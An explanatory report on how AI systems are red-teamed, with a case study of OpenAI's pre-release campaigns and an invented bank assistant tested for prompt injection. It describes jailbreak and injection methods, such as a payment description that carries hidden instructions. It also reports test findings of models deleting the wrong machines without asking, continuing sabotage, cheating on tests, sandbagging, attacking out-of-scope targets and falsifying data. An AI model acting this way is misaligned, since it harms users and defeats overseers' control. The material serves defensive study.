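# Red teaming, application tests and leadership tabletop exercises for AI systems: purposes, resources and audiences

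## What the three kinds of exercise are

Red teaming means assigning people to attack or challenge something their own side has built or planned, to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. Organisations that make or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken up both. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, red-team them before release. Companies that build products on those models run shorter attacks on the products, and boards and senior officials hold tabletop exercises about AI crises.

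Suppose a developer has trained a language model that can help write exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. A bank builds a customer assistant on the model and lets it read incoming messages and look up accounts. The assistant then sends several customers' account details to a stranger.

The developer had tested the model months earlier. Its staff and outside specialists wanted to know how much the model could help a criminal, and whether safeguards prevented it from giving that help. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, and limits on access. Broad testing that covers several kinds of risk and uses several teams of testers is called a pre-release campaign, or full-scope red teaming. The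 findings go to the engineers and, in shorter form, into a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

The bank has a narrower worry, that an outsider could make this assistant reveal another customer's data. Its testers might try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message the assistant will read, to turn it against the bank or its customers. This is an application test, or tactical red teaming. It targets the whole product, including the bank's instructions to the model, the account database and the assistant's permissions. The bank gets a list of the attacks that worked and the fixes they call for.

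In a leadership tabletop exercise, leaders rehearse the decisions they would face in an incident, and no one attacks a live system. After a leak, for example, the board has to decide whether to switch the AI assistant off, who tells customers and the regulator, and what to say before anyone knows how many accounts are involved. A facilitator presents the scenario and adds injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report that records what the exercise revealed and gives each correction an owner and a date.

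Success in one of these exercises does not answer the questions the other two test. A model that refuses every request for an exploit may still leak an account balance, because the bank gave it access to balances and the request looks routine. The bank may fix every leak its testers find while its directors still do not know which of them can order a shutdown.

### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, so red teams and tabletop exercises share an ancestor. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran military simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term as early as the 1960s, according to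 *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024).

The military used "red team" broadly, including for groups that didn't try to break into anything. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, counted stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgment as red teams. One example was a committee chaired by Donald Rumsfeld in 1998, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat from ballistic missiles.

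Cybersecurity mainly adopted the idea of a team that stands in for an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with pioneering such teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. The current US government definition, in the *red team* entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, describes a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. The purpose is to improve those defences by demonstrating both the effects of a successful attack and what works for the defenders.

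*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contained an early proposal to apply red teaming to AI and raised the question of what skills it takes to undermine an AI system. Chatbots then made the term popular. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4. ChatGPT came out that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

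The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines red teaming broadly. Its *What is Red Teaming?* describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. This definition covers both a biologist who questions an unprotected model and a hacker who attacks the server behind a finished product.

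One of the Forum's case studies shows how much two such efforts can differ. After learning of GPT-4 in October 2022, Microsoft gathered more than 20 of its own specialists, in fields from law to security, to find as many kinds of failure as they could in the raw model, without any Microsoft protections. Later, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, in weekly rounds, with the protections in place and a list of known risks to work from. They still found new risks. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the model and the applications, since many risks depend on the context of use.

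### The tabletop and its relatives

The standard definition of a tabletop exercise comes from emergency planning. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a common method for exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). The *HSEEP manual* (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. The programme was still in use in June 2026, when the US government invited public comment on its documentation in the Federal Register (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

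Discussion-based exercises deal with strategy and policy, and they familiarise people with plans or help them develop new ones. The family has four members:

- A seminar is mostly lecture, and gives participants an overview of plans, authorities or ideas.
- A workshop brings a group together to write something, such as a procedure or an agreement.
- A tabletop puts a scenario in front of a group, which works through the problems that a facilitator presents.
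- A game has rules and often two or more teams, and it explores the consequences of the players' decisions.

Operations-based exercises include a real-time response. At the bank, a drill might consist of a single operation, such as cutting the assistant's connection to the account database. In a functional exercise, members of the incident team would do their own jobs under realistic time pressure but would usually only simulate moving people and equipment. A full-scale exercise would involve several organisations and actually move people and equipment. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a page from a training course, ranks seminars as needing the least commitment and full-scale exercises the most.

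The distinction between discussion and operations matters for AI because a board can talk sensibly about shutting down the assistant, but only a drill can show that someone is able to do it.

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by NIST, makes a second distinction. It reserves the word "test" for systems and their components, and "exercise" for people and plans. Cutting the power to a system is a test, while asking staff in a classroom what they would do during a power failure is a tabletop exercise. The pre-release campaign and the application test are both tests under this usage, and only the leadership tabletop is an exercise. The fit is loose, because the guide's tests are measured checks that a system operates as its plan requires, while a red team looks for behaviour that nobody planned. AI practitioners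 also routinely say "red-teaming exercise", and this broader use of the word will probably last.

### Why the names confuse

The security company HiddenLayer complains in *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming* (2024) that the term "red teaming" is "doing triple duty". Much of the confusion comes from the difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow.

Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts in 2023, another of the Forum's case studies, was a capability test. The experts used a special interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and Anthropic taught them how to get past the model's refusals, because the aim was to learn what help the model could give. A safeguard test leaves the protections on and measures how well they work. An attack on a whole product, like the later Bing Chat rounds, also tests everything the company has connected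 to the model. A developer can describe any of the three as having "red-teamed the model", and a reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether a finding concerns dangerous knowledge, a weak filter or a carelessly granted permission.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found the boundary between red teaming and capability elicitation (testing a system to learn what it can do) "particularly unclear". Practitioners also describe red teaming differently. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), some red teamers described their job as playing malicious hackers, while participants from technology companies spoke more of judging a system's responses and the human factors around it. This may be partly because the AI and cybersecurity communities both use the term but work mostly apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review that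 found this separation, and in which no paper recorded a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. Automation makes the term even less clear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that when software sends thousands of fixed prompts to a model, red teaming starts to look like an ordinary safety benchmark.

"Simulation" also has several meanings. HiddenLayer uses "adversary simulation" for a staged attack on a real system. Grance and colleagues call any exercise "a simulation of an emergency", including one that consists entirely of talk. AI developers may also use the word for a statistical replay of past user traffic through a new model. The labels "full-scale" and "tactical" can cause confusion too. A full-scale exercise in emergency planning is unrelated to full-scope red teaming. The Defense Science Board uses "tactical level" for military units in training and programmes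 in development, while tactical red teaming of an AI product is a short test with a narrow aim.

### Two published classifications

HiddenLayer sorts red teaming by the testers' goal. The first category is attacks on deployed AI, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The second is evaluations of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The third is attempts to steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, by breaking into the developer's networks or buildings or by deceiving its staff.

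Majumdar and colleagues divide red teaming into a micro level, which examines the model, and a macro level, which examines the system around it through seven stages of that system's life, from the first idea to retirement. Macro-level red teaming can begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They want managers, lawyers and risk staff to take part because they regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that the AI industry has reduced to finding flaws in models.

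The bank's application test fits easily into HiddenLayer's scheme as an attack on deployed AI, but a pre-release campaign fits only in part. The scheme has a category for the capability tests, but it lists jailbreaks under deployed systems, which leaves no obvious place for a developer that attacks its own safeguards before release. Majumdar and colleagues' levels separate model from system cleanly, but their macro level is so broad that it includes both a two-week attack on an assistant and a debate about the project's purpose. Neither scheme has a category for the leadership tabletop. The macro level comes closest, since it includes a review of incident response procedures, but a tabletop makes directors use those procedures.

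The most useful distinctions are between a model and the product around it and, within a pre-release campaign, between capabilities and safeguards. Theft of model weights is a real danger, but testing for it falls outside all three exercises because it is conventional security work on a company's networks, buildings and staff.

Security professionals may also object to the vocabulary because most application tests are penetration tests on the scale that Harguess and Ward (2025) use in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*. The scale ranks offensive work by depth, from a vulnerability assessment that looks for known problems, to a penetration test that exploits weaknesses within an agreed scope, to a full red team engagement that imitates a real attacker from start to finish.

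### Threat models and attacks

Before red teaming begins, the organisers need a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and which route they would take. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* uses a bank vault as an example. If the bank fears burglars, it gives its red team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a visitor who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks would only make that visitor look suspicious, so a team with the wrong equipment can fail to get in and leave the bank falsely confident in its security.

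The same source gives an example similar to the invented bank's assistant, in which an AI assistant can read and send email and has access to private company data. Attackers who know something about how it works hide instructions that lead it to send them the data. Possible defences include teaching the assistant to ignore such instructions and passing suspicious messages to a human. A threat model this specific also defines what counts as a failure. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every red team write down its threat model, the artifact it is evaluating, the vulnerability it is looking for and its criteria for success.

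A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, which makes it far more serious than a trick that extracts a single answer. Testers with grey-box access can see some internals hidden from ordinary users, such as the label a classifier gave their message or the wording of the policy behind that label. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a defined harmful result. If 6 of 40 hidden instructions make the bank's assistant disclose an account, the rate is 15%.

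| Exercise | Target | Question | Participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release campaign | A frontier model and its safeguards | What serious harm could the model help someone do, and do the safeguards prevent it? | The developer's staff and outside specialists | Findings for engineers and a summary in the system card |
| Application test | One AI product, with its data, tools and permissions | Can a particular kind of attacker make this product cause a particular harm? | A small team of testers and the product's engineers | Attacks that worked, attack success rates and fixes |
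| Leadership tabletop | People, plans and procedures | Who decides what in an AI crisis, and on what information? | Directors, executives or senior officials, with a facilitator | An after-action report |

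## How a frontier model is red-teamed before release

A pre-release campaign begins with choosing which harms to look for and who will look for them. Testers then attack the model, engineers repair what they can, testers attack again, and the developer decides whether to release. The stages overlap because testers often start on prototypes while engineers are still changing the safeguards, and the attacks continue after launch.

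GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, is a good worked example. The most capable of the three is called Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the whole red-teaming campaign, including attacks that succeeded. The outside testers' results in the card are mostly OpenAI's summaries.

### Choosing the risks and the attackers

No developer can look equally hard for every harm, so OpenAI sets priorities in its Preparedness Framework. This policy tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the search for exploitable flaws. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws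 in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. The search for jailbreaks therefore focused on biological and cyber harm. Automated tests with difficult prompts or simulated users covered other subjects, such as conversations about self-harm.

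OpenAI's cyber threat model centres on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread from machine to machine, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The attackers are mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal operations that currently lack the skills, staff or money to succeed. The company also wants to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

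Under this threat model, a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use, because a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step, and a single block ends the attempt. The chance of completing 50 steps is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Real attackers have better odds because they can retry a blocked step, but every retry risks drawing attention to the account. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because it works at every step, so OpenAI told its outside testers to concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

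In its biological threat model, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems, so frequent refusals and bans could stop the project even if one dangerous answer got through. OpenAI has also begun preparing for models that could help experts create new threats. It keeps its scenarios for such threats secret, but has shown them to selected outsiders and used them to design six tasks for red teamers. In early tests, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers wrote while attempting these tasks.

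### Four questions for separate teams

A full-scope campaign tests what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and whether an attacker can break the product around it. These tests require different specialists and often different versions of the model.

For the capability tests, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, examined Sol with the biological content filters off. It concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model's judgement and communication had important limits. Irregular, a security company that measures models' hacking abilities, gave Sol 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none in the hardest group.

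The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Sol on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute cautioned that its network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. OpenAI's researchers gave Sol several days to attack well-protected software. The model found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence against a Critical rating.

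A model's own behaviour needs separate tests because an AI agent can do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI ran its new model, Sol, through replays of employees' past coding sessions and found that it took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case from internal use, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

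Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, tested Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability). It found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Sol's accuracy also held up when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. UK AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases when Sol started a task from scratch. When the testers had Sol take over after sabotage had begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, usually without telling the user.

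METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, examined Sol's software skills as evidence about self-improvement. Sol cheated unusually often, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, so METR did not consider the measurement robust. METR instead relied on other evaluations and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The possibility that a model's conduct will undermine a test of its ability is one reason to have several teams examine the same model.

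Attackers can exploit flaws in the product around a model even when the model itself behaves well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, studied the product before release and attacked it afterwards. Its testers found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless. By combining these with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, they could control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI, and a team that only questioned the model would have missed it.

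### Why testers see more than attackers do

GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive subjects, and a second AI model, the safety reasoner, reviews them and determines whether to block an answer. In Sol and one of the smaller models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems can lose access.

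OpenAI gave its outside testers grey-box access. Private testing companies used a connection to the model that behaved like the product but also showed them the classifiers' labels for each message in real time and the safety reasoner's written reasoning. UK AISI could also read the exact wording of the policies. The institute had more access in its work on biological safeguards the year before, when OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, switched off individual defences on request, and disabled the system that bans accounts.

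Testers get this access mainly because their time is limited. A test team has a few weeks, while real attackers are numerous and have no deadline. Testers who can see which layer blocked them waste fewer attempts and can tell engineers which layer to repair. Testing layers separately can also expose a weak layer that a stronger one normally compensates for.

When testers have extra access, a successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists but gives a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need to find it. According to OpenAI, by the end of the 2025 work UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the full system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. A real attacker who did the same would probably have lost the account before finding a universal attack.

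The testers' inside information only partly discounts a successful attack. Finding a jailbreak may require that information, but using a finished one may not, so one capable discoverer could supply many people. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. Failure is easier to interpret, because an attacker without inside information has an even harder task than the skilled testers who failed with it.

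### Attacks by people and by software

Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, using both human experts and automated methods. All had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they knew its policies and safeguards and could build on attacks used on previous models. This saves time, but testers who have learned a developer's categories of harm may be slower to notice a harm that falls outside them.

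OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks at the same time. The search used more than 700,000 "A100e" GPU hours, a unit based on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do this much work. The methods included reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, with rewards for successful attempts.

OpenAI judged each jailbreak by how many tasks an attacker could complete with it in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems that can take hundreds of actions each. This measures both whether the jailbreak works across different tasks and whether the model remains competent under it. The best jailbreak from the automated search barely reduced Sol's competence. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

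With blocking switched on, the same attack still succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, often enough to be useful to an attacker. OpenAI used the result to strengthen the safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. This is good evidence that the fixes worked against that attack, which the engineers had studied before making them, but much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks the search had not found.

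An August addition to the card covers a second automated tool, GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It was trained through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker improves through repeated contests, and is especially strong at prompt injection. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train new models to resist attacks and to measure their resistance, which creates a risk that a model learns to resist only GPT-Red's attacks.

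The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, and its results show why a separate attacker is useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, while Gray Swan's accounts for repeated attempts. An attack that works once in 200 independent tries has about a 7% chance of working at least once in 15.

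Automated red teaming also depends on the attacking model performing as well as it can. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a developer relies on a model to find jailbreaks and it finds few or none, the safeguards could be strong or the model could have deliberately underperformed. Human testers and unrelated attack software provide a check on the model's results.

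### Severity, repair and retesting

Developers need to rank testers' reports because some matter much more than others. For GPT-5.6, an attack first had to produce forbidden answers to several requests, and graders checked those answers against written criteria for biology and cybersecurity. Attacks that passed went on to longer tests, including CyberGym. OpenAI gave the highest priority to attacks that could get a model to complete a long harmful task. It is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). At present, developers may rate the same jailbreak differently, which makes their reports hard to compare.

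In the 2025 work on biological safeguards, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain classifiers. In some configurations, harmful material could pass in or out unmoderated. Testers found this problem only because they examined the whole product.

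After each repair, the testers try again. SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is an example. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. One early version, with the outer classifiers off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026.

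Versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. A team that tested only the finished product would have missed that one layer of safeguards provided almost no protection. This gap would have become dangerous if an attacker had bypassed the classifiers.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacking and repairing the GPT-5.6 safeguards. In every round up to the publication of the system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain. Some allowed users to carry out long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The institute often developed the jailbreaks within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

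UK AISI had also jailbroken the previous model. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's red teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Repeated success against successive models suggests that OpenAI was fixing individual vulnerabilities faster than it was removing their common cause. UK AISI's results also show the limits of the automated search, because a small number of experts found other jailbreaks even though the search had used 700,000 GPU hours and ended with a score of 0%.

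### The decision to release

OpenAI's engineers summarised the safeguards and test results in an internal report. They gave less detail in the public card and left out anything that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, made a recommendation based on the report, and the company decided that the safeguards were sufficient for general release.

OpenAI did not require Sol to be free of universal jailbreaks before release. It says that some probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them hard to find. It also argued that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself, and that an attacker who got past one safeguard would still face others, including the loss of the account. Finally, OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access would help defenders more than attackers.

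The weakest part of this case is the evidence on how long it takes to find a jailbreak. UK AISI often took hours, but it had access that ordinary attackers don't have, and the card gives no comparable figure for people without that access. Readers can therefore conclude that determined experts will break the safeguards, but not how soon others will. Much of the argument for release also depended on limits to Sol's abilities, which the next model didn't have.

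Testing went on after launch. OpenAI planned to run automated attacks continuously, kept a team ready to respond to new reports, and continued its work with UK AISI and other outside testers. The team tries to reproduce each new jailbreak, block it and test the fix. A system card describes the model and its safeguards at one point in this process, and OpenAI may change either afterwards.

### What changed in later campaigns

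GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 by less than two months, but its campaign differed in several ways.

| | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | High | Critical |
| Sources of cyber harm in the threat model | Malicious users | Malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | More than 700,000 GPU hours | About 200,000 GPU hours in one measured part |
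| Four private organisations | Reported weaknesses, which OpenAI addressed before launch | Found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria |
| UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | None in the card's section on jailbreak testing |

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. The company's experts told it to attack a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of causing the most serious harm, so its case for release relied more on the safeguards and the model's conduct. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards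 and improved the model's conduct.

The testers put new emphasis on retrying jailbreaks from earlier campaigns, a practice known as regression testing, and on trying systematic variations of them. Neither approach produced a successful exploit on the benchmark that OpenAI used to measure severity. A search for new methods did find additional jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. The smaller number of GPU hours covers only one part of the effort and counts only the computing that Astra itself used, not the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attack software had become more efficient, so the smaller number does not show that OpenAI searched less.

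Astra's safeguards were probably much stronger than Sol's. The private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, which looks like the most encouraging result in the card, and their grey-box access strengthens it. However, the card describes this access more narrowly than in July, as feedback on which stage had blocked a request, and the severity criteria had also changed. Most importantly, the card's account of jailbreak testing includes no round by UK AISI, the team with the best record against the previous two models.

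UK AISI tested Astra's conduct, and its results differed sharply from OpenAI's. After its agents broke into another company's systems during an earlier test, OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. UK AISI instead simulated a hacking test in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's clean result in OpenAI's test therefore applies to only one kind of temptation. UK AISI also warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour in real conditions harder to predict.

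Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing time was short and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

OpenAI also used Astra to attack the company's own monitoring. Researchers asked the model to do ordinary coding work while secretly completing a harmful side task, such as switching off a monitor, inside a copy of OpenAI's systems. A monitor designed for this test, which could see the model's reasoning and actions, caught nearly every successful sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI now also requires its most capable models to pass tests of their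 conduct before employees can use them widely, so part of the campaign comes before wide internal use.

GPT-6.2 Astra's campaign widened the scope again. Its predecessor's card contained threat models for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the new card added one for AI self-improvement. Such a threat model has to include harm that begins inside the developer's own research programme, where limits on public access offer little protection.

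Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the earlier Claude Fable 5, classifiers that detected cyber work handed it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed much like the older model in Anthropic's cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Red teamers inside and outside the company attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards because anyone who got past the classifiers would reach the stronger model.

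When a developer gives some users access to a model with fewer restrictions, a test result applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked. OpenAI, for example, gives such access to approved security professionals. In one of its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create demonstration exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under the version for approved defenders.

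## How a deployed AI application is tested

A company that deploys a model writes instructions for it, connects it to documents and databases, gives it tools and makes it available to users. Any of these steps can create a weakness that the model's developer could not have found. For example, if the model can issue refunds, a misleading sentence in an email can cause it to refund money the company doesn't owe.

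The same model can also resist attacks in one product and fail in another. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

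An application test targets the finished product. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. Attacks should also pass through the product's filters before reaching the model, as a real attacker's messages would.

### Planning a test of the bank's assistant

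Suppose the invented bank has expanded its assistant to read customers' emails, search internal documents and issue refunds. Before launch, the bank has to decide what to protect and from whom.

Microsoft's AI red team uses a five-part scheme for such decisions. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, illustrate it with an assistant that summarises email:

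- The system is the whole product under test, in this case the email assistant.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate, such as a scammer.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures are the attacker's methods, from broad stages down to exact steps. Here the scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to display a malicious link.
- The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible. Language models often struggle to tell instructions from data.
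- The impact is the harm that follows. A user who clicks the link might lose data or install malware.

Microsoft's team starts with the impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, which keeps the test tied to real harm. The bank's testers likewise start with three harms: disclosure of another customer's account details, a refund the bank does not owe, and disclosure of the bank's internal rules for spotting fraud. An outsider with only an email address might want the account details, while a dishonest customer might want the refund or the fraud rules.

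The testers then map the entry points, every place where an attacker's text could reach the model. These include emails, with their attachments and quoted earlier messages as well as the text a customer types. Internal documents count if outsiders can contribute to them, for example through complaint forms that staff file. Results returned by the assistant's tools are also entry points.

Entry points are easy to overlook. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at the bank Bunq in which an attacker sent a customer €0.02 with instructions hidden in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real transactions. Bunq had guardrails against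 prompt injection, but they missed this attack because the description looked like ordinary payment data. The article comes from Blue41, the security company that ran the test, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that filters are not enough, but the test is still good evidence that a payment description can carry an attack.

Before attacking anything, the bank's testers write down what will count as failure and which control should prevent it.

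| Threat | Evidence of failure | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email makes the assistant disclose another customer's account details | The account system returns a record that does not belong to the verified sender | The account system allows lookups only for the customer whose identity the bank has verified |
| A customer obtains a refund the bank does not owe | The payment system pays a refund that matches no charge, exceeds the charge or goes to a different account | The payment system checks every refund against the original charge and account, and staff approve large refunds |
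| A customer extracts the bank's fraud rules | The document search returns a restricted passage during a customer's session | The document search checks the customer's permissions before it returns anything |

Each failure shows up in a system's records, so testers do not have to rely on what the assistant writes. If the document search returns a restricted passage, the test fails even when the assistant leaves it out of its reply. OWASP recommends this standard because the data has already gone somewhere it should not have.

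The controls are outside the model because hidden text can override the model's instructions. Even if the bank instructs the assistant never to refund more than the original charge, a cleverly written email might get it to approve a larger refund. A payment system that compares the two amounts will reject that refund whatever the model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

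Failure criteria also need to cover partial success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attack runs against one agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Two grading methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but very different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). Grading results also differed in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covered 19 models, where an AI grader rated 19.6% of attack runs successful on average, while a simpler rule-based check gave 15.4%.

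A test is awkward to score when the bank's assistant requests a fraudulent refund and the payment system rejects it. The testers should record that the model failed and the control worked. If they record only a pass, the bank will not know that it depends entirely on the payment system to stop such refunds.

### Attacking, repairing and retesting

The testers begin with ordinary requests. They ask for a refund that the bank owes and another that needs staff approval, to confirm that the controls work when nobody is attacking. Without this check, they could not tell a control that failed under attack from one that had never worked.

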